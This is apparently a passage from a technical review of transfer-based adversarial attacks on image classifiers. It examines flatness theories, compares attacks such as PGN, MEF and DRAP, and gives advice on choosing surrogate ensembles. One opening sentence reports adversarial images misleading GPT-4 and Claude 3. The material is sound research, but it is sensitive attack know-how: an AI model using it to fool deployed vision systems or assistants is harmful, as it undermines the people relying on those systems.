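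The team also tested TPA on commercial systems, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. One volunteer rated how well each system's answer matched the picture. If the two lowest ratings count as success, the attack succeeded on 56 of 100 images with GPT-4 and 62 with Claude 3. The ratings show that TPA images can mislead these systems, but they don't show that flatness is the reason, because they cover no other attack.

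TPA did much worse when Qiu and colleagues ran it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, they report 60.5% success, while Fan and colleagues report 98.7%. The rerun used ten steps instead of 20, but Fan and colleagues found that this changed results by less than 1%. Plain MI-FGSM also scored lower in the rerun, at 50.5% versus 68.6%, so the images or models probably explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues warn that the lack of standard evaluation criteria may bias comparisons of transfer attacks, and the gap between the two TPA results is large enough to reverse its ranking.

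### Other theories of flatness

Qiu and colleagues reject Fan and colleagues' conclusion, saying that it ignores second-order and higher terms. This is a misreading, since the conclusion depends on the second-order term. They offer their own bound on the gap:

$$|D(x)|\le\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{\|\delta\|^n}{n!}\big[R_n(F)+C_n+R_n(G)\big]$$

$R_n$ is the average change in a model's $n$th derivative within a neighbourhood, with the loss itself as $n=0$, and $C_n$ is the average difference between the two models' $n$th derivatives. The researchers argue that $\|\delta\|$ is far below 1, so the $n=0$ term dominates and an attack need only flatten the loss itself. But their proof measures $\delta$ by its Euclidean length, which can reach about 24 at 16/255. The factors for $n=1$, 2 and 3 are then about 24, 288 and 2,304.

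The bound also measures flatness around the original photograph, whereas MEF flattens the loss around the adversarial example. Even if the surrogate were perfectly flat, the bound would still include the difference between the models and the target's own sharpness. An upper bound cannot establish that flattening the surrogate is either necessary or sufficient for practical transfer, though Qiu and colleagues call it "necessary and sufficient". *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also derives a bound that combines flatness with the difference between models.

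Newer attacks define flatness differently. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) criticises RAP and PGN for ignoring curvature and adds it to the attack's objective. The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, none of which is positive at a true maximum of the ordinary loss, so the negative trace there equals the curvature sum in Fan and colleagues' bound. Their theory is therefore used to justify seeking flatness that includes curvature.

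The attack in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) penalises low-loss points along the route between the current image and the nearby minimum of the ordinary loss, not only at that minimum. The paper reports that this attack did best in all its experiments, but the attack also examines more points and so collects more information about the surrogate. The success rates alone therefore can't show that path flatness is the reason it did best.

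### Deceptive flatness

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* describes another way a flatness measure can fail, which it calls deceptive flatness. The loss may be flat right around an image but drop sharply a little further away. An attack that finds only small gradients near the image will then treat the whole region as flat. The paper suggests that unstable surrogate training or a loss function that has levelled off may cause this.

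Deceptive flatness is mainly a sampling problem. PGN's formula should avoid it because it uses the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, and the loss can't drop sharply there unless the gradient is large somewhere. The actual attack checks only 20 random points, so it can miss a sharp drop. Any attack can also miss a drop outside its search radius.

The proposed remedy, the adversarial flatness attack (AFA), combines the two earlier measures. It penalises

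$$\beta\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x)-\ell(x')\big]+(1-\beta)\,r\max_{x'}\|\nabla\ell(x')\|_2$$

with β = 0.5 and $x'$ within distance $r$ of the image. The first part is the largest drop, as in RAP, and the second is the steepest gradient, as in PGN. AFA estimates them from four gradients, $g_0$ to $g_3$, at each sampled point and its close neighbours. It also uses momentum to steer later samples away from those it has already drawn.

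The first version of AFA ran into trouble after about seven steps, when its combined gradient changed sign. The researchers fixed this by adding the neighbours' gradients directly:

$$g_0+\lambda\big[\beta(g_1-g_0)+(1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)\big]+g_1+g_2+g_3$$

The fix made the attack much more successful but left the flatness penalty with almost no effect. The paper's settings give a λ of about 0.003, so the four gradients have nearly equal weights and the update is close to their plain average.

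AFA still beat PGN. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, AFA's average success rate was 91.9% on six ordinary convolutional networks and 68.2% on four adversarially trained ones, compared with 87.0% and 62.1% for PGN. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gains were smaller, at 3.3 and 1.8 points. Both attacks took ten steps with 20 samples per step, but AFA used four gradients per sample and PGN used two, so the gains could come from the new measure, the doubled computation, or both.

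### Averaging without flatness

The average gradient over a neighbourhood is also the gradient of the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}[\nabla\ell(x+\Delta)]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}[\ell(x+\Delta)]$$

An attack that averages gradients climbs a smoothed copy of the loss surface. The smoothing may lead it to a flat region, but it can also help by making the general slope easier to follow where the original surface is rough.

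Suppose the surrogate's loss for a single pixel is $u+0.5\sin(10u)$, while the target's is $u$. The surrogate's gradient, $1+5\cos(10u)$, varies between −4 and 6 and has the wrong sign at about 44% of points. Its average over one full period is 1, the same as the target's gradient. Averaging the surrogate's gradient would therefore make the attack transfer better, even though the target's loss has a constant slope and no flat region.

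Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggest that averaging accounts for much of the improvement in transfer. They ran the attacks below on the NIPS 2017 images at 16/255. The mean results for ordinary targets cover 28 pairs of convolutional networks, and those for defended targets cover two surrogates and seven defences. GNP and FEM are other flatness attacks.

| Attack | What it tries to make high | Ordinary targets | Defended targets |
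|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Loss at the image | 57.9% | 22.2% |
| RAP | Lowest loss nearby | 77.7% | 21.5% |
| TPA | Loss at the image, minus average slope nearby | 65.6% | 21.0% |
| GNP | Loss at the image, minus steepest slope nearby | 69.1% | 26.5% |
| PGN | Same as GNP | 88.2% | 55.8% |
| FEM | Average loss nearby | 86.2% | 46.8% |
| MEF, ten steps | Average loss around the worst nearby point | 89.9% | 60.7% |
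| MEF, 20 steps | Same | 94.8% | 64.3% |

FEM has no separate penalty for slope or curvature, yet it came within 2 points of PGN on ordinary targets. With a ResNet surrogate, FEM did slightly better than PGN, at 90.8% versus 89.9%. PGN led by 9 points on defended targets, which could be because of its penalty or because it uses more gradients.

Qiu and colleagues classify GNP and PGN as having the same objective, but PGN did 19 points better on ordinary targets and 29 points better on defended ones. The difference must come from how the two attacks implement that objective. TPA, which penalises slopes around the image without averaging the loss there, did worse than FEM on both groups of targets, but this comparison is less certain because TPA's results are disputed.

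RAP and TPA improved on MI-FGSM against ordinary targets but not against defended ones, so even if flatness explains their gains, the benefit doesn't extend to every type of target.

### Computation and the path taken

MEF is the best test of whether extra computation explains the gains. It needs one gradient per sample and PGN needs two, so MEF computes half as many gradients as PGN with ten steps and the same number with 20. It outperformed PGN in both cases. Qiu and colleagues also gave five data-augmentation attacks 40 gradients per step, for the same total as 20-step MEF. On six difficult targets, the best of these attacks averaged 52.5%, compared with 55.1% for ten-step MEF and 65.3% for 20-step MEF. Computing more gradients is therefore not enough by itself to produce the gains.

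However, comparing MEF and PGN at equal computation doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because MEF then takes twice as many steps, uses a different neighbourhood and has an extra momentum term for its samples. That momentum term alone added about 10 points, and increasing the samples per step from five to 20 added 6.4.

The other studies are less well controlled. Fan and colleagues ran each attack for 20 steps, but TPA computes many more gradients per step than MI-FGSM. Ge and colleagues' penalty test comes closer to isolating flatness because it adds a single component, but that component also requires extra gradients and uses information from a second point.

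The attacks also differ widely in how steady their direction is. Qiu and colleagues ran four of them for 100 steps and measured the cosine between successive gradients after success had levelled off. It averaged 0.10 for RAP, 0.25 for PGN, 0.38 for FEM and 0.88 for TPA. As with momentum, a steadier direction may improve transfer by moving the image further within the budget, without any change in flatness.

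*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* (2025) argues that sampling a neighbourhood improves transfer between models but weakens the attack on the surrogate. Two images with different flatness may therefore also have different losses on the surrogate, and either difference could affect transfer.

### What a clean test would need

One test would vary only the flatness term in PGN, setting δ to 0.5 to penalise steep gradients, 0 to ignore them and −0.5 to reward them. If every version sampled neighbours in the same way and computed both gradients at each one, all three would need the same amount of compute. The researchers would then compare images with the same surrogate loss and the same distance from the original. If flatness helps, transfer should fall steadily from the first version to the third.

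Even then, the three versions would take different paths. A stricter test would make two copies of each finished adversarial example, then move one to a flatter spot and the other to a sharper one. Both moves would have the same length and use the same number of gradients, and the copies would end with equal surrogate loss and equal distance from the original photograph. If the flatter copies consistently transferred better, that would be much stronger evidence that flatness itself causes transfer, because the copies share everything up to the last move.

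Both tests need a measure of flatness that none of the attacks directly optimises. It should be taken at several distances and include a search for the worst direction. Repeating the tests at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 16/255, on ordinary and defended targets from both architecture families, would show whether any effect is general.

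## Diversity and flatness tested in one experiment

Most of the attacks described so far change either the ensemble or the search for a flat region. Wang and colleagues concluded from their 2026 benchmark that doing both tends to improve transfer. Meixi Zheng and colleagues tested the combination in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025, since revised). They derived a bound with one term for flatness and another for the difference between surrogates and targets, designed an attack to reduce both terms, and then removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed.

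### A bound with four terms

The theory treats surrogates and targets as draws from two different populations of models. The surrogates might all be ResNets, for instance, and the targets mostly transformers. Let $R_S(x)$ and $R_T(x)$ be the average attack loss of image $x$ in each population, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a fooled model counts as 0 and any other as 1, $R_T(x)$ is the attack's failure rate on targets. The attacker can compute only $\hat R_S(x)$, the average over the $K$ surrogates they hold. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

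$$R_T(x)\le\underbrace{\hat R_S(x)}_{\text{surrogate loss}}+\underbrace{\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x+e)-\hat R_S(x)}_{\text{sharpness}}+\underbrace{\frac{D}{c_1}+c_2r}_{\text{discrepancy}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_K}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The surrogate loss is the ensemble loss on this scale. Sharpness is defined as before, here for nudges $e$ of Euclidean length up to ρ. The discrepancy $D$ measures how differently the two populations respond to images that fool the surrogates (those with $R_S \le r$). The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between $D$ and $r$. The sampling term accounts for the chance that the $K$ surrogates are unrepresentative of their own population.

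The proof splits the target loss into $R_S$ and the gap $R_T-R_S$ and bounds each separately. The discrepancy term bounds the gap. For $R_S$, Zheng and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, a standard learning-theory result that usually limits how much worse a classifier does on new images than on its training images. The overfitting analogy lets them apply it to an adversarial image and its surrogates.

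A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution of noisy copies of the perturbed image. The bound weakens as this distribution gets farther from a reference distribution, which the attacker must fix before looking at the surrogates. The proof centres the reference distribution on the original image, so larger perturbations weaken the bound.

To get from the cloud of noisy copies back to the image itself, the proof assumes that random noise would not lower the image's average loss over the surrogate population, which is plausible near a minimum. It then replaces the average loss of the noisy copies with the loss at the worst point within distance ρ, since most copies lie that close. This replacement loosens the bound and is the only step that introduces sharpness. The proof therefore supports lowering the average loss nearby, as FEM does, at least as strongly as it supports lowering the worst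 loss nearby.

### Three versions of the discrepancy

In its simplest version, the discrepancy is the largest gap between the two populations on any image that fools the surrogates well enough:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\sup_{x':\,R_S(x')\le r}\big|R_T(x')-R_S(x')\big|$$

The attacker's image is one of these, so its gap can't exceed the largest. This is true by definition and doesn't show how to shrink the gap, but the definition does exclude differences between models that don't affect successful adversarial examples.

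A version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises an ensemble for missing a type of weakness. Suppose that on some image, models fall into two types with different losses. If a share $p$ of the targets and a share $q$ of the surrogates belong to one type, the discrepancy is at least

$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If a quarter of the targets belong to that type, the minimum discrepancy is zero when a quarter of the surrogates do too, 0.06 when an eighth do, 0.60 when 1% do, and infinite when none do. Including a few surrogates of that type is therefore much better than including none.

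The third version, based on the chi-squared divergence, divides the squared gap by the variance of the surrogates' losses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that surrogates should vary as much as possible, even within one architecture. But the variance also increases $c_2$. Suppose the gap on one image is 0.2. Raising the variance from 0.04 to 0.16 lowers the discrepancy from 1 to 0.25, but with the best constants and $r$ equal to the surrogates' average loss, the whole term is 0.2 in both cases. Because the variance cancels out, this version doesn't justify preferring varied surrogates.

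### Why the bound is only a guide

The sampling term is

$$\varepsilon_K=\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{\rho^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{d}}\Big)^2\Big)+\ln\frac K\delta+c}{2(K-1)}}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, γ is the greatest length of the perturbation and $c$ grows only logarithmically. (The paper defines γ as the cap on each pixel, but the proof needs the Euclidean length, which can be 518 times as large for these images.)

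The experiment used 200 surrogates and images with 268,203 pixel values each. With a neighbourhood as large as the budget (ρ = γ) and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 15, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take about 47,000 surrogates.

Changing ρ doesn't make the bound useful. A neighbourhood as large as the budget always contains the original photograph, which most surrogates classify correctly, so the worst loss in it is close to 1. Shrinking the neighbourhood to an eighth of the budget, the size the attack searches, raises the sampling term to about 38.

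The theorem also assumes that the surrogates are independent draws. The experiment used 40 successive checkpoints from each of five training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to be alike. If each run counted as a single draw, $K$ would be 5 and the sampling term about 108. The bound can therefore help in choosing a method to try, but the evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

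### A separate nudge for each model

The attack, DRAP, is a successor to RAP, which lowers the loss at the worst point near the image. With an ensemble, RAP uses one nudge that raises the members' average loss. But members with different weaknesses have different worst points, and a shared nudge may be a poor compromise. DRAP finds a separate nudge $e_k$ for each member:

$$\min_x\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{\|e_k\|_\infty\le\rho}L(f_k(x+e_k),y)$$

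Each update uses one model. The attack first takes five steps of 0.1/255 per pixel that increase that model's attack loss, then computes the gradient at the resulting image and adds it to the momentum. It returns to the image from before those five steps and moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. The next update uses a model of the next architecture. The loss-increasing steps begin only after 25 updates because they slow the attack's early progress, and starting them immediately lowered average success by 0.5 points.

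The nudge changes each pixel by at most 0.5/255, an eighth of the 4/255 budget. PGN and MEF sampled points at two to three times their budgets, so DRAP comes much closer to testing local flatness.

Zheng and colleagues chose five surrogates from four groups of models. The ordinary models were the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-B. The robust (adversarially trained) models were another ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S. The team trained each surrogate for 40 more epochs at a fairly high learning rate and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. DRAP used each of the 200 checkpoints once.

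The 31 targets came from the same four groups: ten ordinary convolutional networks, seven ordinary transformer-type models, ten robust convolutional networks and four robust transformer-type models. "Transformer-type" includes networks such as PoolFormer, which keeps the transformer's layout without self-attention. The images were the 1,000 from NIPS 2017. The researchers preferred a budget of 4/255 because strong attacks succeed relatively easily at 16/255 and a recent detector was worse at detecting adversarial images at the smaller budget.

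### Comparison with 19 other attacks

The table shows untargeted success for DRAP and eight of the 19 rivals.

| Attack | Ordinary convolutional | Ordinary transformer-type | Robust convolutional | Robust transformer-type | All 31 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 40.4% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 11.9% | 22.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 55.1% | 23.2% | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.1% |
| RAP | 45.2% | 19.5% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 25.4% |
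| PGN | 66.1% | 27.1% | 16.5% | 13.2% | 34.5% |
| AdaEA | 53.8% | 20.9% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 31.6% |
| SMER | 58.5% | 24.3% | 21.8% | 19.0% | 33.8% |
| Common weakness attack | 59.6% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| SIA | 82.9% | 49.2% | 17.5% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| DRAP | 80.3% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% | 46.2% |

DRAP had the highest average, but SIA came within 1.1 points and beat it on both groups of ordinary targets. SIA applies different random transformations to different regions of the image. It has no flatness term and used only the five original surrogates. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, transforming the input imitates a wider range of models, so SIA's result suggests that variety can achieve most of DRAP's success without an explicit search for flatness. *BlackboxBench* (2023), an earlier benchmark with the same lead author, also ranked SIA first among untargeted transfer attacks.

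DRAP's lead comes from the robust targets, where SIA did little better than I-FGSM. Even there, AdaEA came within half a point of DRAP on transformer-type models. Adding DRAP to SIA raised SIA's average to 51.1%, with gains on all four groups, but adding RAP instead lowered it to 41.5%.

DRAP attacked 200 checkpoints, while each of the 19 methods it was compared with attacked five models, so the scaling law implies that DRAP's larger ensemble alone should help. DRAP computed 1,075 gradients per image and I-FGSM computed 1,000, so computation during the attack doesn't explain DRAP's lead over I-FGSM. But DRAP needed a total of 200 epochs of extra training that the other methods didn't need.

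Most of DRAP's original lead over RAP and the common weakness attack seems to come from its checkpoints and the settings that went with them, such as momentum. When Zheng and colleagues adapted the two attacks to use the same 200 checkpoints, average success rose from 25.4% to 43.9% for RAP and from 34.5% to 44.9% for the common weakness attack, leaving DRAP only 2.3 and 1.3 points ahead. The adapted RAP also beat DRAP on ordinary transformer-type targets, 47.0% to 42.6%. The value of a separate nudge for each model is less clear, because the adapted RAP also took much larger nudging steps, at 2/255 instead of 0.1/255.

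### Removing the search for flatness

Zheng and colleagues then turned off the nudges and kept the same checkpoints. Average success fell from 46.1% to 43.6%. Most of the drop was on ordinary transformer-type targets, from 42.6% to 36.3%. Success fell by 2.5 points on ordinary convolutional networks and by less than a point on each robust group.

They repeated the test with three input transformations: gradient smoothing (TI), random resizing and padding (DI), and Admix, which blends in parts of other images.

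| Added to DRAP | All targets, with nudges | All targets, without | Ordinary transformer-type, with nudges | Ordinary transformer-type, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.1% | 43.6% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| TI | 46.5% | 44.3% | 44.4% | 38.5% |
| Admix | 46.8% | 45.7% | 43.2% | 40.1% |
| DI | 51.2% | 50.1% | 56.6% | 53.2% |

The nudges helped in every row, but the average gain was only 1.1 points with DI or Admix. These transformations may already provide part of the benefit, since they also make the attack use gradients from altered copies of the image.

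Together with the earlier results, the ablation allows a rough comparison between flatness and the larger ensemble.

| Average success on all targets | Five models | 200 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| No search for flatness | 22.2% (I-FGSM) | 43.6% |
| Search for flatness | 25.4% (RAP) | 46.1% |

Searching for flatness added about 3 points with either ensemble, while the 200 checkpoints added about 21 with or without the search. The 21 points overstate the checkpoints' effect, because both attacks in the right-hand column also use momentum and update the image on one model at a time. The gain without flatness is still 13.5 points over MI-FGSM, which uses momentum and reached 30.1% with five models.

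The ablation is better controlled than most tests of flatness, but it is not conclusive. Each nudge requires five extra gradients, so the full attack computed over five times as many as the version without nudges. The attacker might have gained as much by using that computation on more checkpoints or transformed images. A control with random nudges of the same size would also show whether the uphill direction matters. Success rose as the researchers enlarged the nudges from zero and fell once the nudges became too large, as expected if the loss close to the image matters. However, the ablation compares success rates, not the flatness of the finished images.

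### Removing a group of surrogates

To test diversity, Zheng and colleagues removed each of the four groups of surrogates in turn and measured success on targets from the removed group.

| Group removed | Checkpoints removed | Success on matching targets before | Success after | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80 | 80.3% | 47.8% | 32.5 |
| Ordinary transformer-type | 40 | 42.6% | 35.2% | 7.4 |
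| Robust convolutional | 40 | 24.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |
| Robust transformer-type | 40 | 20.2% | 16.6% | 3.6 |

The losses are not directly comparable, because removing the ordinary convolutional group took away two of the five architectures and left ViT-B as the only ordinary one. One of the ten targets, ConvNeXt-L, is also a larger version of the surrogate ConvNeXt-T. The full attack fooled ConvNeXt-L on 77.4% of images, compared with 26.2% for DRAP with only ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

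For the robust groups, the damage is greater than it looks from the raw figures. Even I-FGSM scored 11.9% on robust transformer-type targets, and some of that is probably ordinary error. The full attack added only 8.3 points, so losing 3.6 of them is substantial. But removing the robust ResNet-50 made little difference on robust convolutional targets, apparently because the robust XCiT-S was a good substitute.

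Removing half of a group's checkpoints had little effect, and keeping only a quarter still worked much better than keeping none. This is consistent with the Kullback–Leibler version of the discrepancy, which gives a small penalty for thin coverage of a group and a large one for missing it entirely. In theory the penalty for a missing group can be infinite, but DRAP still fooled ordinary transformer-type targets 35.2% of the time without any ordinary transformer as a surrogate. It also did better than the five rival methods in the same test when they lost that group.

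### Training method or architecture

Among ordinary models, removing surrogates of one architecture family usually reduced transfer to the other family as well, and the same was true among robust models. But removing ordinary surrogates had little effect on transfer to robust targets, and vice versa. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' weaknesses differ more by training method than by architecture family. They advise an attacker with few surrogates to mix ordinary and robust models before mixing convolutional networks and transformers.

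Other work also gives evidence of a divide between ordinary and robust models. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the success rate of LGV, which also builds its ensemble from checkpoints, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained defence from 2020. Collecting checkpoints evidently helps little if the ensemble does not share the weaknesses of robust models.

Two smaller ensembles test the advice more directly. Zheng and colleagues used them to compare DRAP with attacks that are hard to adapt to many architectures. Both ensembles contained an ordinary ResNet-50. One added ViT-B, which has a different architecture, and the other added a second ResNet-50 trained to be robust. The attacks ran for 80 updates at 4/255 and 50 updates at 16/255.

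| Added to ResNet-50 | Budget | Ordinary convolutional | Ordinary transformer-type | Robust convolutional | Robust transformer-type | All 31 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4/255 | 73.1% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 39.1% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 69.9% | 21.4% | 22.3% | 17.0% | 36.8% |
| ViT-B | 16/255 | 94.9% | 70.1% | 27.7% | 18.9% | 57.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 97.3% | 75.5% | 66.7% | 54.8% | 77.0% |

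At 4/255, adding the transformer gave better results on average, and much better results against ordinary transformers. At 16/255, adding the robust ResNet-50 gave better results against every group of targets, including ordinary transformers. In targeted attacks at 16/255, the ensemble with the robust ResNet-50 produced the chosen label for 32.6% of images on average, compared with 17.5% for the ensemble with ViT-B. Mixing training methods first is therefore good advice for large budgets or robust targets, but not for a small budget against ordinary transformers.

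Smoothness could explain the difference, since adversarial training increases it and it seems to matter more at larger budgets. *Defense That Attacks* reports an advantage for adversarially trained surrogates, also at 16/255, which fits the results at the larger budget.

### ConvNeXt as a hybrid surrogate

Zheng and colleagues consider the exact architecture within each group secondary. Replacing ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 barely changed the results. Using VGG-19 instead lowered success on ordinary convolutional targets by 2.6 points, and using Inception v3 lowered it by 5.2. Both had little or no effect on the robust groups.

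They identify ConvNeXt-T, which mixes convolutional and transformer design, as the exception. In the next table, the ordinary surrogates vary while both robust ones stay.

| Ordinary surrogates | Ordinary convolutional targets | Ordinary transformer-type targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ViT-B | 67.4% | 30.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 67.6% | 29.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ViT-B | 71.4% | 37.8% |
| ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, ViT-B | 80.3% | 42.6% |

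ConvNeXt-T alone did about as well as ResNet-50 and ViT-B together, so an attacker limited to one ordinary architecture can use it in place of a model from each family. It also helped more than ViT-B against ordinary transformer-type targets. Removing ConvNeXt-T from the full ensemble lowered success on those targets by 12.1 points, compared with 7.4 for removing ViT-B. This agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding that ConvNeXt-T belongs in the same similarity group as the transformer Swin-T.

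The last two rows are evidence against treating architecture as secondary. Adding ResNet-50 to an ensemble that already covered both families raised success by 8.9 points on convolutional networks and 4.8 on transformer-type models. Some of this gain may come from having more checkpoints and updates.

### Larger budgets and smaller images

DRAP needs enough updates to use its checkpoints. At the usual perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps, it averaged 69.1%, well behind SMER at 80.7% and the common weakness attack at 78.9%. Ten updates let it use only two checkpoints of each architecture. It reached 83.9% with 50 updates and 86.8% with 200, while the other two attacks stayed at ten steps. Each DRAP update uses one model, whereas each step of the common weakness attack uses all five. Comparing the two is therefore not quite fair at ten updates, where DRAP gets less computation, or at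 200, where it gets far more.

In the main targeted test, also at 16/255, DRAP produced the chosen label on 77.6% of images for ordinary convolutional targets and 56.4% for ordinary transformer-type targets. SIA, the best rival on both, reached 62.0% and 41.5%. On the robust groups, DRAP and AdaEA were nearly tied, at 13.4% and 13.3% on convolutional networks and 11.4% each on transformer-type models. DRAP's large ensemble and search for flatness gave no clear advantage on these robust models over AdaEA with five surrogates.

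The ranking of attacks can also change with the dataset and the surrogates. *TransferBench* tested ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that existing methods fail to generalise to harder settings. DRAP had a similar problem in Zheng and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 120 checkpoints of three architectures (an ordinary ResNet-50, an ordinary ViT and a robust WideResNet) at a budget of 8/255. DRAP had the best average over 20 targets (63.2%, compared with 62.0% for SIA) because it led on robust convolutional networks. On ordinary transformers, however, it reached only 80.6%, slightly below MI-FGSM with three models (81.4%) and far below SIA (94.2%).
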